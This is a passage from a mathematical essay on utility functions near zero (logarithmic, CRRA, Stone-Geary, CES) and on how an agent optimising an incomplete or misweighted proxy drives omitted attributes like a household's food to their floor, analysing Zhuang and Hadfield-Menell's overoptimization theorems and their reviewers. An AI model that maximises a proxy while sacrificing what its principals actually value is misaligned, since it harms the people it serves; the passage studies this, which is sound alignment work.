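The other reason concerns hours worked. American wages rose greatly after the Second World War, but hours worked per person of working age showed no clear trend, while output and consumption grew at fairly steady rates. Economists want their models to be able to produce *balanced growth*, a path on which all the main quantities grow at constant rates. King, Plosser and Rebelo (1988) restricted preferences for this purpose in *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I*.

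The argument is short when utility is additive, which means that it is the sum of a function u(c) of consumption and a function of leisure. Working one more hour earns the wage w, which buys consumption worth w·u′(c). It costs an hour of leisure. A household that can choose its hours works until the two are equal:

w · u′(c) = marginal utility of leisure.

If hours stay constant, so do leisure and the right-hand side. If wages and consumption grow at the same rate, w is a fixed multiple of c, so c·u′(c) must stay constant while c grows. Calling that constant b gives u′(c) = b/c, and integrating gives u(c) = b ln c plus a constant. King and colleagues' restriction comes from how long people work, but it leads to the same equation that Bernoulli derived from a premise about what money is worth to people.

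Suppose wages and consumption both double. With logarithmic utility, the pay for an hour buys twice as much, but each extra unit of consumption is worth half as much, so the household has no reason to change its hours. If utility were the square root of consumption, an hour's pay would be worth 41 percent more than before, and the household would work longer. With γ = 2, an hour's pay would be worth half as much as before, and the household would work less.

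Steady growth also requires a constant interest rate. Every CRRA utility function is consistent with this, because marginal utility, c^(−γ), shrinks at a constant rate when consumption grows at a constant rate. Utility must be logarithmic (γ = 1) only because hours worked must also stay constant.

The logarithm is required only if the economist also assumes that utility is the sum of separate terms for consumption and leisure. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) restates the general result of King and colleagues, in which utility can be a power of consumption multiplied by some function of hours. The square root of consumption times leisure belongs to this family. It also allows balanced growth with constant hours, and it equals zero when consumption is zero. An economist can therefore match the facts about wages and hours with a utility function that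 is bounded below.

Boppart and Krusell report that balanced growth with constant hours has dominated applied macroeconomics, and that the main argument for it is the postwar American record of steady hours. They argue that this record is not typical. In data for 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, hours worked per head fall by about 0.46 percent a year, which halves them in 150 years. The earliest figures are partly extrapolations, but other data show similar declines, and hours kept falling in most countries after the war. In the United States, hours per head held steady only because a much larger share of people took jobs, while hours per worker kept falling.

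Falling hours do not fit additive logarithmic utility. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and hours fall by 0.46 percent, consumption grows by about 1.54 percent. Under log utility, an hour's pay then becomes 0.46 percent more valuable to the household each year, which gives people a reason to work more. For them to choose shorter hours, marginal utility must fall faster as consumption grows than it does under log utility. At these growth rates γ must be at least 1.3, and if the burden of an extra hour is proportional to the hours already worked, γ must be 1.6.

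CRRA utility with γ above 1 falls even faster near zero than the logarithm. If both functions are scaled to have value 0 and slope 1 at c = 1, then at c = 0.001 the logarithm is −6.9 and the function with γ = 1.6 is −103.5. This correction does not clearly strengthen the case for unlimited loss, however, because the curvature was inferred from people whose consumption was rising for generations, and the comparison applies it to people with almost nothing. Boppart and Krusell describe their utility functions as quantitatively close to the usual ones in some ways, and their purpose is to explain the trend in hours.

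### How far down the evidence reaches

The grain economy's behaviour depends little on utility near zero. Starting from 0.01 units of capital and with steady weather, people eat 0.18 units in the first year and more in every later year. We can therefore replace ln c, for consumption below 0.1, with its tangent line at 0.1, which has slope 10, without changing the plan. The new function is still concave, and the old plan still satisfies every balancing equation, so the planner goes on saving 28.5 percent. But the new function has a finite slope at zero and a value there of only −3.30, so we can't tell from the planner's savings whether the true utility function falls without bound.

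The same holds for hours of work. If a country's consumption has grown for 150 years, the record can at most show that c·u′(c) was constant between the first year's consumption and the last. Replacing the utility curve with a straight line anywhere below that range would leave all the household's choices unchanged. Boppart and Krusell's theorem determines the function at every positive level of consumption only because it requires balanced growth to be possible from any starting wage and consumption, however small. That requirement is reasonable for a model that should not depend on units or starting dates, but data on rich and growing countries can't confirm it for people close to starvation.

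Theorists have treated logarithmic utility's lack of a lower bound mainly as a technical matter. Olson and Roy (2005), in their survey *Theory of Stochastic Optimal Economic Growth*, begin with utility functions that are continuous from zero upwards, and so finite at zero. They separately assume infinite marginal utility at zero, to keep consumption positive. They note in a footnote that the basic results also hold for logarithmic utility, although its value at zero is minus infinity.

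Olson and Roy cite an example by Leonard Mirman and Itzhak Zilcha in which bad shocks bring the best path arbitrarily close to zero with probability one, even though the production function is infinitely steep at zero. In such an economy, the shape of utility at very low consumption would affect what the planner does. The convenience of the formula and the trend in hours give no reason to think the logarithm is the right shape there, because both concern behaviour along a growth path, where consumption is ordinarily far from zero. Economists did not offer either as evidence about extreme poverty.

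Bernoulli and the growth models both take the logarithm of a total. Bernoulli's x covers everything that can satisfy any want, and c in a growth model is all consumption added together. A household with utility ln(food + leisure) has logarithmic utility in that sense. If its agent spends nearly all the food money on outings, the total stays at ten units and the household loses no utility. The argument about an omitted attribute works only if utility falls without bound as that one attribute nears zero, however much the household has of the others.

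## When does infinite marginal utility at zero mean utility without a lower bound?

Marginal utility is the slope of utility, so adding it up over a stretch gives the change in utility over that stretch. If u(x) is the utility of an amount x of one attribute, with the others held fixed, then

u(1) − u(x) = area under the marginal utility curve between x and 1.

Utility falls without bound as x nears zero exactly when the area under the marginal utility curve between zero and one is infinite. If that area is finite, utility at zero is u(1) minus the area.

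The Inada condition at zero requires only that marginal utility rise without limit as the attribute nears zero. Utility itself can still approach a finite limit, because the area under the marginal utility curve is finite if the spike at zero narrows fast enough. *Existence of an endogenously complete equilibrium driven by a diffusion* allows for both cases in its definition of the Inada conditions, noting that the limit of the utility function at zero "may equal −∞".

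Whether utility has a lower bound depends on how fast its slope grows as the attribute is repeatedly halved. Each halving covers a stretch half as wide as the one before. If the slope at least doubles every time, the utility lost per halving never shrinks, so the total loss has no limit. If the slope always grows by no more than some fixed factor below two, the losses shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the factor stays below two but approaches it, the total can be finite or infinite. The slope of ln x doubles each time, so every halving lowers utility by 0.69. The slope of √x grows by only 41 percent each time, so the losses starting from x = 1 are 0.29, 0.21, 0.15 and so on, which add up to 1. The slope of −1/x quadruples, so the losses from the same starting point are 1, 2, 4 and so on.

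| x | √x | ln x | −1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −4.61 | −100 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | −13.82 | −1,000,000 |

All three functions satisfy the Inada condition at zero, but between the last two rows the square root falls by about 0.1, the logarithm by 9.2 and −1/x by nearly a million.

### The CRRA family

All three functions belong to the CRRA family, apart from constants that don't affect the argument. Its usual formula is

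u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

with ln x in its place when γ = 1. The square root has γ = ½ and −1/x has γ = 2. Because marginal utility is x^(−γ), every member with γ above 0 meets the Inada condition at zero.

The area under the marginal utility curve x^(−γ) between x and 1 is (1 − x^(1−γ))/(1 − γ) when γ is not 1. If γ is below 1, the power of x vanishes as x goes to zero, and the area approaches 1/(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, the exponent is negative and the area grows without limit. At γ = 1 the area is ln(1/x), which also grows without limit. Utility is therefore unbounded below exactly when γ is at least 1, and logarithmic utility, where γ = 1, is the borderline case.

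Mathematicians who study investment sometimes have to treat utility functions that equal minus infinity at zero separately from those that are finite there. *Duality Theory for Robust Utility Maximisation* (2020) has a separate theorem for the functions that equal minus infinity. The common examples it gives are the logarithm and x^p/p with p negative, which is CRRA utility with γ above 1.

Losses can be large even when utility is bounded below. With γ = 0.99, utility can fall by at most 100 from its value at x = 1. It has fallen by 12.9 at x = 10^(−6), compared with 13.8 for the logarithm, and by 50 only when x is about 10^(−30).

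Losses can also be small when utility is unbounded below. Take −ln(1 − ln x) for x between 0 and 1. Its slope, 1/(x(1 − ln x)), is smaller than the logarithm's and never quite doubles as x halves, but the area under the slope's curve is still infinite. As x falls from 1 to one millionth, the function falls by only 2.7. It falls by 10 only when x has more than 9,500 zeros after the decimal point. A person with this utility function could in principle suffer an unlimited loss, but would lose far less at any attainable level than someone with the bounded function above.

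Averaging utility functions that share a lower bound gives a function with that lower bound. *Asymptotic Optimal Strategy for Portfolio Optimization in a Slowly Varying Stochastic Environment* (2016) builds investors' utility functions by averaging powers of wealth whose exponents all stay below some number less than 1. Its proof shows that these averages equal 0 at zero wealth and have infinite slope there. Adding even a small multiple of the logarithm removes the lower bound. For example, √x + 0.01 ln x falls without bound as x nears zero, although it is only about −0.14 when x is one millionth.

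### Why the implication runs one way

A concave function that falls without bound as x approaches some finite point c from above must become infinitely steep there. To prove it, choose any fixed d to the right of c. Since the slope of a concave function never falls as one moves left, the slope at x is at least as large as the average slope between x and d:

u′(x) ≥ (u(d) − u(x))/(d − x).

As x approaches c, u(x) goes to minus infinity, so the numerator grows without limit. The denominator never exceeds d − c, so the slope must also grow without limit. For example, if c = 0 and d = 1, the slope must be at least 100 at any point where the function is 100 units below its value at 1.

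The converse fails because the square root function has infinite marginal utility at zero but a finite value there. So we can't infer that having no food is infinitely bad just because the first crumb has enormous marginal value.

The proof needs both conditions. Concavity, or diminishing marginal utility, prevents utility from falling in steps as x nears zero. Without it, utility could be ln x + sin(ln x), which always increases with x and has no lower bound, but has a slope of zero at about x = 0.043, again at about 0.00008, and at infinitely many points closer to zero.

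The point c must also be finite, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose attributes can fall far below zero, do not need steep utility. Their paper instead uses a counterpart to the Inada condition at infinity, as part of a sufficient condition for overoptimization when floors are low enough. The sufficient condition applies when utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum of resources. It requires that marginal utility per unit of resources never rise as an attribute grows, and that it tend to zero. Putting more resources into the attributes that the proxy rewards then eventually adds too little utility to make up for the utility lost from the others.

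### Stone-Geary utility and a subsistence level above zero

The point where utility diverges can also lie above zero. In 1950 Roy Geary derived a utility function with this property, in a comment on earlier work by Lawrence Klein and Herman Rubin. Richard Stone estimated the demand equations that follow from it in 1954, using British data. Economists now call it *Stone-Geary utility*:

U = β₁ ln(x₁ − g₁) + β₂ ln(x₂ − g₂) + …

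Each x_i is the amount of one attribute, each β_i is a positive weight, and each g_i is a subsistence level that the person must exceed. If every g_i is zero, the function is the logarithm of Cobb-Douglas utility.

Suppose the household needs more than two units of food and has no subsistence level for leisure, so that its true utility is ln(food − 2) + ln(leisure). With ten units of money, its best choice is six units of food and four of leisure, which gives a true utility of 2.77. If an agent that knows only about leisure cuts food to 2.1 units, true utility is −0.24. At 2.001 units it is −4.83, and at 2.000001 it is −11.74. Utility falls without bound as food nears two units, even though the household still has food, so a physical floor on food limits the loss only if the floor is above two units.

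Strictly speaking, this function can't satisfy the Inada condition at zero, because its formula is undefined when food is zero. The condition has to apply instead at the point where the formula stops being defined. For investors whose wealth must stay above some level a, *In which Financial Markets do Mutual Fund Theorems hold true?* (2007) imposes the Inada conditions at a, and its results carry over with minor changes.

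Moving the point of infinite marginal utility from zero to g doesn't by itself make utility fall without bound. The function √(food − 2) is infinitely steep at two units of food, but its value there is 0. Utility falls without bound near g if and only if the area under the marginal utility curve, from g to any higher amount, is infinite.

If g is negative, neither property holds. With g = −1, food contributes ln(food + 1), which has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 when food is zero. The curve falls without bound only as food approaches −1, and the amount of food can't be negative.

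If we extend Stone-Geary utility below the subsistence level by giving every amount of food up to two units a utility of minus infinity, a household with 1.9 units would count as no better off than one with none. The function therefore describes how people spend money above subsistence better than it measures how badly off they are below it.

### Substitutes, complements and essential attributes

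An attribute is *essential* if no amount of the others can make up for its absence, meaning that every state without it is worse than every state with a positive amount of every attribute.

When utility is a sum with one term for each attribute, food is essential exactly when its term falls to minus infinity at zero. If that term is finite at zero, a household with no food and ten units of leisure is better off than one with a small enough amount of food and one unit of leisure. If the term goes to minus infinity, no amount of leisure can make up for having no food. Being essential and causing an unlimited fall in utility are therefore easy to confuse, but a utility function that is not a sum can have one property without the other.

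The usual example is constant-elasticity utility, which economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

u = (w·food^ρ + (1 − w)·leisure^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ is a nonzero number below 1. The elasticity of substitution between food and leisure is 1/(1 − ρ), so a higher ρ means easier substitution. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) gives Sprite and Coca-Cola as an example of substitutes, which have ρ above 0. Left and right shoes are complements, which have ρ below 0.

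Differentiating the formula gives

marginal utility of food = w·(u/food)^(1−ρ).

Marginal utility near zero depends on the ratio in brackets, u/food. If ρ is between 0 and 1, leisure alone keeps u above some positive level, so the ratio and marginal utility both grow without limit as food shrinks. If ρ is negative, u shrinks in proportion to food when food is scarce, so the ratio approaches a finite number and marginal utility at zero is w^(1/ρ).

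Shoes are an example of the second case. Someone with ten right shoes and no left shoe has no usable pair. The first left shoe makes only one pair, so its value is finite, even though the right shoes are useless without any left ones.

*Wariness and Poverty Traps* (2025) lists the corresponding properties of a CES production function. With ρ between 0 and 1, an economy without capital still produces output, yet the marginal product of capital at zero is infinite. With ρ below 0, it produces nothing without capital, and the marginal product at zero is finite.

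The table shows both cases for a household with ten units of leisure and equal weights. For ρ = ½ the formula becomes ¼(√food + √leisure)². For ρ = −1 it becomes 2·food·leisure/(food + leisure), which has the same form as the production function 2KL/(K + L).

| food | utility, ρ = ½ | marginal utility of food, ρ = ½ | utility, ρ = −1 | marginal utility of food, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
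| 0.01 | 2.66 | 8.2 | 0.02 | 1.996 |
| 0.000001 | 2.50 | 791 | 0.000002 | 2.00 |

With ρ = ½, food is not essential, even though its marginal utility is infinite at zero. A household that has five units of each attribute and loses all its food is as well off as before if its leisure rises to twenty units. With ρ = −1, the marginal utility of food never exceeds 2, but food is essential. A household with 0.1 units of food can't reach a utility of 0.2 even with a million units of leisure.

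The line between the two cases is less sharp in practice than in the definition, because an attribute that isn't essential can still be impossible to replace with any resources a household could have. Replacing five units of food takes 5·2^(1/ρ) units of leisure, which grows rapidly as ρ falls towards zero. It is 20 units for ρ = ½, 5,120 for ρ = 0.1, and about 6 × 10^30 for ρ = 0.01.

Utility does not fall without bound in any of these cases. When the weights add up to one, CES utility is a kind of average of the two amounts, so it never drops below the smaller amount, which cannot be negative. If the household has ten units of money, its utility is 5 at an even split, so the loss from any proxy is at most 5. An agent that cuts food to zero causes a loss of 2.5 with ρ = ½ and 5 with ρ = −1.

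As ρ approaches zero with equal weights, CES utility approaches the Cobb-Douglas form √(food × leisure). Here food is essential and its marginal utility at zero is infinite, but utility only falls to 0 when food runs out, so even together these two properties do not guarantee that utility falls without bound. However, if a concave utility function falls to minus infinity as food runs out, whatever the amount of leisure, then food is essential and its marginal utility grows without limit.

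The table below compares the functions, with leisure held at some fixed positive amount.

| True utility | Marginal utility of food at zero | Is food essential? | Does utility fall without bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(food + 1) + ln(leisure + 1) | 1 | no | no |
| √food + √leisure | infinite | no | no |
| CES, ρ = ½ | infinite | no | no |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 2 | yes | no |
| √(food × leisure) | infinite | yes | no |
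| ln(food) + ln(leisure) | infinite | yes | yes |
| −1/food − 1/leisure | infinite | yes | yes |
| ln(food − 2) + ln(leisure) | undefined; infinite at 2 units | yes, more than 2 units | yes, at 2 units |

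## How does leaving out one attribute make true utility fall without bound?

An agent whose objective leaves out food will trade food away however bad the rate of exchange. In the household with ten units of money, let x be leisure and y food. True utility is ln x + ln y, the budget requires x + y ≤ 10, and the agent maximises ln x. This time there is no standing order with the grocer, so food can get arbitrarily close to zero. The household starts from its best split, five units of each.

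| food y | leisure x | gain in the proxy so far | true utility | true utility lost per unit of proxy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.588 | 2.20 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.683 | −0.01 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 | 0.692 | −2.30 | 998 |
| 0.000001 | 9.999999 | 0.693 | −11.51 | about 10 million |

The last column gives the true utility lost per unit of proxy gained at each point. Moving a small sum from food to leisure raises the proxy by 1/x per unit of money and lowers true utility by 1/y − 1/x, so the loss per unit of proxy is x/y − 1. The proxy can gain a total of only 0.69, but moving more money out of food always raises it a little, so the agent continues while true utility keeps falling.

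The agent does more harm the more exactly it optimises, but true utility falls without bound only as the gap between the agent's score and the highest possible score shrinks to zero. If the agent stops once this gap is 0.01, it leaves about 0.1 units of food and a true utility of −0.01. If it stops at 0.001, it leaves about 0.01 units and a true utility of −2.30.

The same proxy can raise true utility at first. If the household starts with eight units of food and two of leisure, its true utility is 2.77. As the agent moves money from food into leisure, true utility rises to 3.22, then falls, dropping below its starting value once food is under two units. A household that checked only the first few weeks would conclude that the proxy works.

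### The model and its first theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this situation to any number L of attributes. A state of the world s is a list of numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute. A cost function C limits resources by requiring C(s) ≤ 0. For the household, C = x + y − 10. Each attribute i also has a floor bᵢ, and the feasible set contains the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and every sᵢ ≥ bᵢ. True utility U and the cost function are both continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is always better and uses more resources. The proxy is a continuous function of fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them.

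The agent moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. Its proxy score approaches the highest value that the feasible set allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The model assumes nothing else about the path, so the results hold for any method of optimising.

By Theorem 1, if the path converges to a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute k is above its floor at s*. Lowering k slightly reduces the cost, because the cost function is strictly increasing. Since the function is also continuous, there is then room to raise some attribute j that the proxy rewards. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*. But the agent's proxy score approaches the highest feasible value along the path, so no feasible state can score higher than s*. Therefore k must be at its floor.

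Theorem 1 makes precise a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Neth points out that the proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with the omitted attribute. For example, an agent that knows only about leisure would also stop buying the household's cigarettes. The theorem therefore predicts where omitted attributes end up, but not whether that is bad.

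The proof requires attributes to compete for resources. Suppose the household has five units of money that can only be spent on groceries and five that can only be spent on leisure. Once the agent has spent the five units for leisure, cutting food frees no money it can use, so its score no longer depends on food. It may leave the meals alone or let them spoil, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

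If leisure also requires food, say half a unit per unit of leisure for picnics, the agent has to buy food to raise its score. It ends with 3.33 units of food and 6.67 of leisure, for a true utility of 3.10, only 0.12 below the best possible. The theorem's cost function excludes such cases, because extra food here makes more leisure attainable. The risk to an omitted attribute therefore depends on whether the agent needs it for something the objective includes.

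### The compactness condition

Theorem 2 deals with the harm that optimisation does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u-costly* if it eventually brings true utility down to the level u or lower, whichever path the agent takes. Their *compactness condition* requires that, for every level u, the states within the resource limit that have true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The set is always closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires it to be bounded. This means that moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring true utility below u. The floors are not part of the condition, so the set can include states in which an attribute lies below its floor.

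According to the theorem, the compactness condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of that attribute is below B.

Compactness is enough for the result, and the proof starts by fixing a utility level u and an omitted attribute k. Let G be the set of affordable states that have true utility of at least u and respect every floor except that of k. If G is empty, every feasible state has true utility below u. Otherwise, some state g in G has the highest proxy score in G, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a nonempty compact set.

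Taking a little of k away from g frees resources to add a little of an attribute that the proxy rewards. The new state scores higher than g, so it can't belong to G. It is feasible if the floor of k is low enough to permit the cut, and this condition determines B. The agent's score approaches the highest feasible value, so it eventually exceeds the score of g. While its score stays above that of g, the agent is outside G, where every feasible state has true utility below u. Without compactness the argument fails, because the proxy might have no highest value in G, and the agent could then raise its score forever without leaving G.

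In the household example, for u = 0, G contains the affordable splits with xy ≥ 1. Of these, the split with the most leisure has 0.101 units of food. An agent that can cut food below 0.101 units will therefore end with a true utility below 0. To end below −2.30, it must be able to cut food below about 0.01 units, and to end below −100, it must be able to cut food below about 4 × 10^(−45) units.

The floor must therefore also be low. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper which carries the paper's earlier title, gives compactness as the one key criterion. The published version adds a second, a low enough floor for at least one omitted attribute, so for a given floor the theorem may not guarantee any harm.

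The proof of the converse is less secure. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path on which true utility keeps returning to at least u. In one of the two cases, they define the proxy on a sequence of states and use Tietze's extension theorem to extend it to all other states. Their model requires a proxy to be continuous and to increase with every attribute, but the theorem guarantees only continuity. The argument for unlimited loss uses only the forward direction.

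### Vanishing sensitivity

Compactness is hard to judge by inspection, so Proposition 1 gives the sufficient condition described earlier, that as an attribute grows, its marginal utility per unit of resources never rises and tends to zero. The paper calls this ratio the *sensitivity* of the attribute. For the household, the sensitivity of food is 1/y, the extra utility per coin spent on it. The proposition also requires that utility and cost be sums over the attributes, and that each extra unit of an attribute use some minimum amount of resources.

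Resources are limited, so any large enough change must take them from some attributes and give them to others. Each unit given adds less utility than the last, eventually almost none, while each unit taken away lowers utility by at least as much as it did at the start. Past a certain point, each unit moved therefore lowers utility by at least some fixed net amount. The agent can keep moving units without limit, so utility falls without bound.

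If prices are constant, the requirement that sensitivity tend to zero is the Inada condition at infinity. The condition at zero is not needed. Suppose a household values leisure and savings, and can borrow to take its savings below zero. An amount s of either attribute adds ln(1 + s) to true utility when s is positive and s when it is negative, so marginal utility never exceeds 1. The two amounts can add up to at most 10. An agent whose objective includes only leisure borrows 100 units and spends 110 on leisure, which leaves true utility at about −95. If the lender sets no limit, true utility can fall without bound.

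If each attribute instead added s to true utility at every level, borrowing would do no harm, because each borrowed coin would buy an outing worth as much as the coin. True utility would stay at 10. Sensitivity would be 1 everywhere, and compactness would fail.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example is a weaker illustration than they suggest. True utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers' proxy covers only advertising revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy is the sum of those two, the agent raises each to 7.07 and lets content diversity and community well-being fall to zero. It has no reason to push them below zero, because negative values also have positive squares and so use up resources. True utility ends at 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20, and it cannot fall below −20 in any feasible state.

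The paper nevertheless says that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. Compactness holds, but the model also requires the cost function to increase below zero, and this one does not. The example shows a proxy doing good at first and harm later, but it can't show an unlimited loss.

### Logarithmic utility in the theorem

The theorem does not apply directly to the household's food and leisure, because it needs a utility function with a finite value at every list of real numbers, and ln y has no value when y is zero or negative. A change of scale solves the problem. Measure leisure by p = ln x and food by q = ln y. True utility becomes p + q, and a state is affordable when

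e^p + e^q ≤ 10.

Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing for all real p and q, as the model requires. As food approaches zero, q approaches minus infinity, so q has no lower bound even though food cannot fall below zero.

Neither p nor q can exceed ln 10, or 2.30, since neither amount can exceed ten units. If p + q is at least u, each of them must therefore be at least u − 2.30. These states lie in a square where p and q both range from u − 2.30 to 2.30, so the set is bounded and the compactness condition holds. Theorem 2 therefore applies, so omitting either attribute can bring true utility below any level.

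Proposition 1 doesn't cover this case because it requires a minimum cost per unit of q, and here there is none. Raising q by one unit multiplies the amount of food by 2.7, which costs almost nothing when food is scarce. Sensitivity is utility per coin, which is 1/y however one measures food.

An example in Neth's paper is mathematically equivalent to the household with 20 units of money and base-2 logarithms. True utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and 2 raised to the power of happiness plus 2 raised to the power of beauty may not exceed 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone, with a floor of zero for beauty, lowers true utility from 6 at the starting point (3, 3) to about 4.25. That floor corresponds to spending one unit of money on beauty. Without a floor, happiness would approach 4.32 while true utility fell without bound.

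The square root fails the compactness condition. If true utility is √x + √y, the set of affordable states with a utility of at least 3 is unbounded. A household with 9.5 units of leisure gets 3.08 from leisure alone, so it belongs to this set whatever its amount of food, and q can go to minus infinity. However, the forward proof works for one level at a time, and the set is compact for any level between √10 (about 3.16) and the maximum of 4.47. An agent that omits food can therefore bring true utility below any level above √10, but never below √10 itself.

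In general, suppose true utility is a sum of continuous, increasing terms, one for each attribute. Suppose also that amounts can't be negative and that the budget limits each of them. After the change of scale, compactness holds exactly when every term falls to minus infinity as its attribute nears zero. Within the CRRA family, this means γ must be at least 1. The condition therefore excludes every utility function with a lower bound, which Neth counts as an objection to it.

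The condition is stricter than necessary for any particular omission. If true utility is ln(food) + √leisure, compactness fails because of leisure, but an agent that ignores food can still cause an unlimited loss. An agent that ignores leisure can cause a loss of only 1.55. Theorem 2 covers all possible omissions at once, but someone who knows which attribute is missing needs to check only that one.

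### Doubts about the assumptions

One of the four reviewers who assessed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, found the mathematics correct but thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that everything strictly increases. The reviewer also thought the paper didn't discuss the meaning of this assumption enough. In the reviewer's plain restatement, Theorem 2 is close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far fails to lower utility arbitrarily far only if one can move arbitrarily far without lowering utility arbitrarily far.

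That describes the logic fairly, but the theorem still reduces a vague fear to a property we can check, which the logarithm has and the square root lacks. The same reviewer wanted the paper to assume linear utility and a convex set of feasible states. The logarithmic household fits those assumptions once we measure its attributes by their logarithms, so the simpler version would still have covered it.

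Another reviewer called it unjustified to assume that utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Food is a counterexample to strict increase, since a tenth meal in one day makes nobody better off. This hardly affects the unlimited loss, which comes from very small amounts of the omitted attribute, where more is clearly better.

A third objection was that the model assumes an AI system capable of arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test the objective for each. This objection has weakened since 2020, because developers now build agents for general use. The same reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single value, can represent human preferences at all, a doubt that applies to every utility function in this argument. The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper acknowledged the concerns about realism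 but recommended the paper for formalising "accepted lore".

The remaining reviewer focused on the paper's remedies for avoiding the theorem's conclusion. One remedy is an agent that keeps every omitted attribute constant while it optimises the rest. The reviewer objected that if a growing tree's height is not in the proxy, the agent has to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. When the household has eight units of food and two of leisure, a coin is worth 1/2 if spent on leisure and 1/8 if spent on food. The household can then safely tell the agent about leisure alone, as long as the agent does not waste money and the household steps in before food falls too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility near the current state. But as the reviewer objected, the household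 has to know its true utility function to identify those attributes, and if it knew that function, it could give the agent that function instead of a proxy.

### Misjudging a good and forgetting it

An objective can mention food and still give it the wrong weight. Suppose an agent goes shopping for a household whose true utility is

U = c₁ ln x₁ + c₂ ln x₂ + … + c_k ln x_k,

where x_j is the amount of good j and the weight c_j measures how much the household cares about it. The agent has the right formula but only estimates of the weights. With a fixed budget, it buys until the last coin spent on each good adds the same amount to estimated utility. This makes its spending on each good proportional to that good's estimated weight. The best plan would make it proportional to the true weight. Subtracting one utility from the other, the budget and the prices cancel, which leaves

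loss = c₁ ln(true share₁/estimated share₁) + … + c_k ln(true share_k/estimated share_k),

where a good's share is its weight divided by the total of all the weights.

The loss is the total true weight multiplied by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true and estimated shares, a standard measure of how far one set of shares lies from another. The divergence is zero when the shares agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite when an attribute's estimated share is zero but its true share is not.

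Take two goods with true weights 3 and 6 and estimates of 0.2 and 1.2. The true shares are 1/3 and 2/3, and the estimated shares are 1/7 and 6/7. The loss is 3 ln(7/3) + 6 ln(7/9), which is 2.54 − 1.51, or about 1.03. Both estimates are far too low, but only the shares matter, because the agent spends the whole budget either way. Now let the estimate for the first good shrink while the other stays at 1.2:

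| estimated weight of the first good | share of the budget it gets | loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% | 1.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 6.7 |
| 0.002 | 0.17% | 13.5 |
| 0 | none | infinite |

Misjudging a good causes a finite loss of utility. Each further tenfold cut in the estimate adds almost 7 to that loss, so the loss grows without bound as the estimate nears zero and is infinite when the good is left out.

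Even a slight suspicion that a good matters can therefore keep the loss finite. Utility is linear in the weights, so an agent that is unsure about them can use their averages. Suppose the household values food and leisure equally, with a weight of 1 each, but the agent thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that food matters, with a weight of 1 if it does. It then gives food a weight of 0.01 and spends about 0.1 of its ten units on it. The loss is 3.24, which is serious but finite.

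Random errors in the estimates do limited damage on average. If each estimate is the true weight multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average loss is at most Cσ²/2, where C is the sum of the true weights. The logarithm of each factor averages zero, so only the error in the total of the weights contributes to the average loss, and that contribution can't exceed this bound. A typical error multiplies or divides a weight by 2.7 when σ = 1 and by 20 when σ = 3. For the household that values food and leisure equally, C is 2, so the bound is 1 when σ = 1 and 9 when σ = 3.

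Simulations of this model generate 1,000 random budget splits, rank them from lowest to highest estimated utility, and compare their true utility. When σ = 1, average true utility rises with rank all the way to the top, so the agent does best by picking the highest-ranked split. When σ = 3, average true utility rises only until about the 950th place and drops sharply among the top 50. An agent that picks a split at the 95th percentile then does better than one that picks the highest-ranked split. The drop is larger when there are few goods and when their true weights are similar.

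Whether the loss is finite depends on the shape of the proxy as well as on which attributes it includes. The agent in the shopping model always buys some of every good it gives any weight, because the marginal value of that good in its objective is infinite at zero. Suppose the household instead tells the agent to maximise 2x + y, which rises with both leisure and food. The agent spends all ten units on leisure, and the household's true utility, ln x + ln y, again falls without bound even though the objective includes both goods.

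*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves a general result about proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The frontier of the feasible set consists of the states in which one can't have more of one attribute without having less of another. If the feasible set is bounded, some such proxy leads a strong optimiser to a true utility of η or less exactly when true utility is η or less somewhere on the frontier. In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but one proxy that rises with both makes it sacrifice satisfaction completely.

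For the household, every split that uses the whole budget is on the frontier, including the one without food. If true utility is √x + √y, the lowest it can fall is therefore 3.16, the same as when the proxy omits food. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that they are likely. But 2x + y is not an unusual objective, since people often combine goals by adding them with weights. An infinite slope at zero in the proxy would prevent the disaster.

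### The same loss as a case of Goodhart's law

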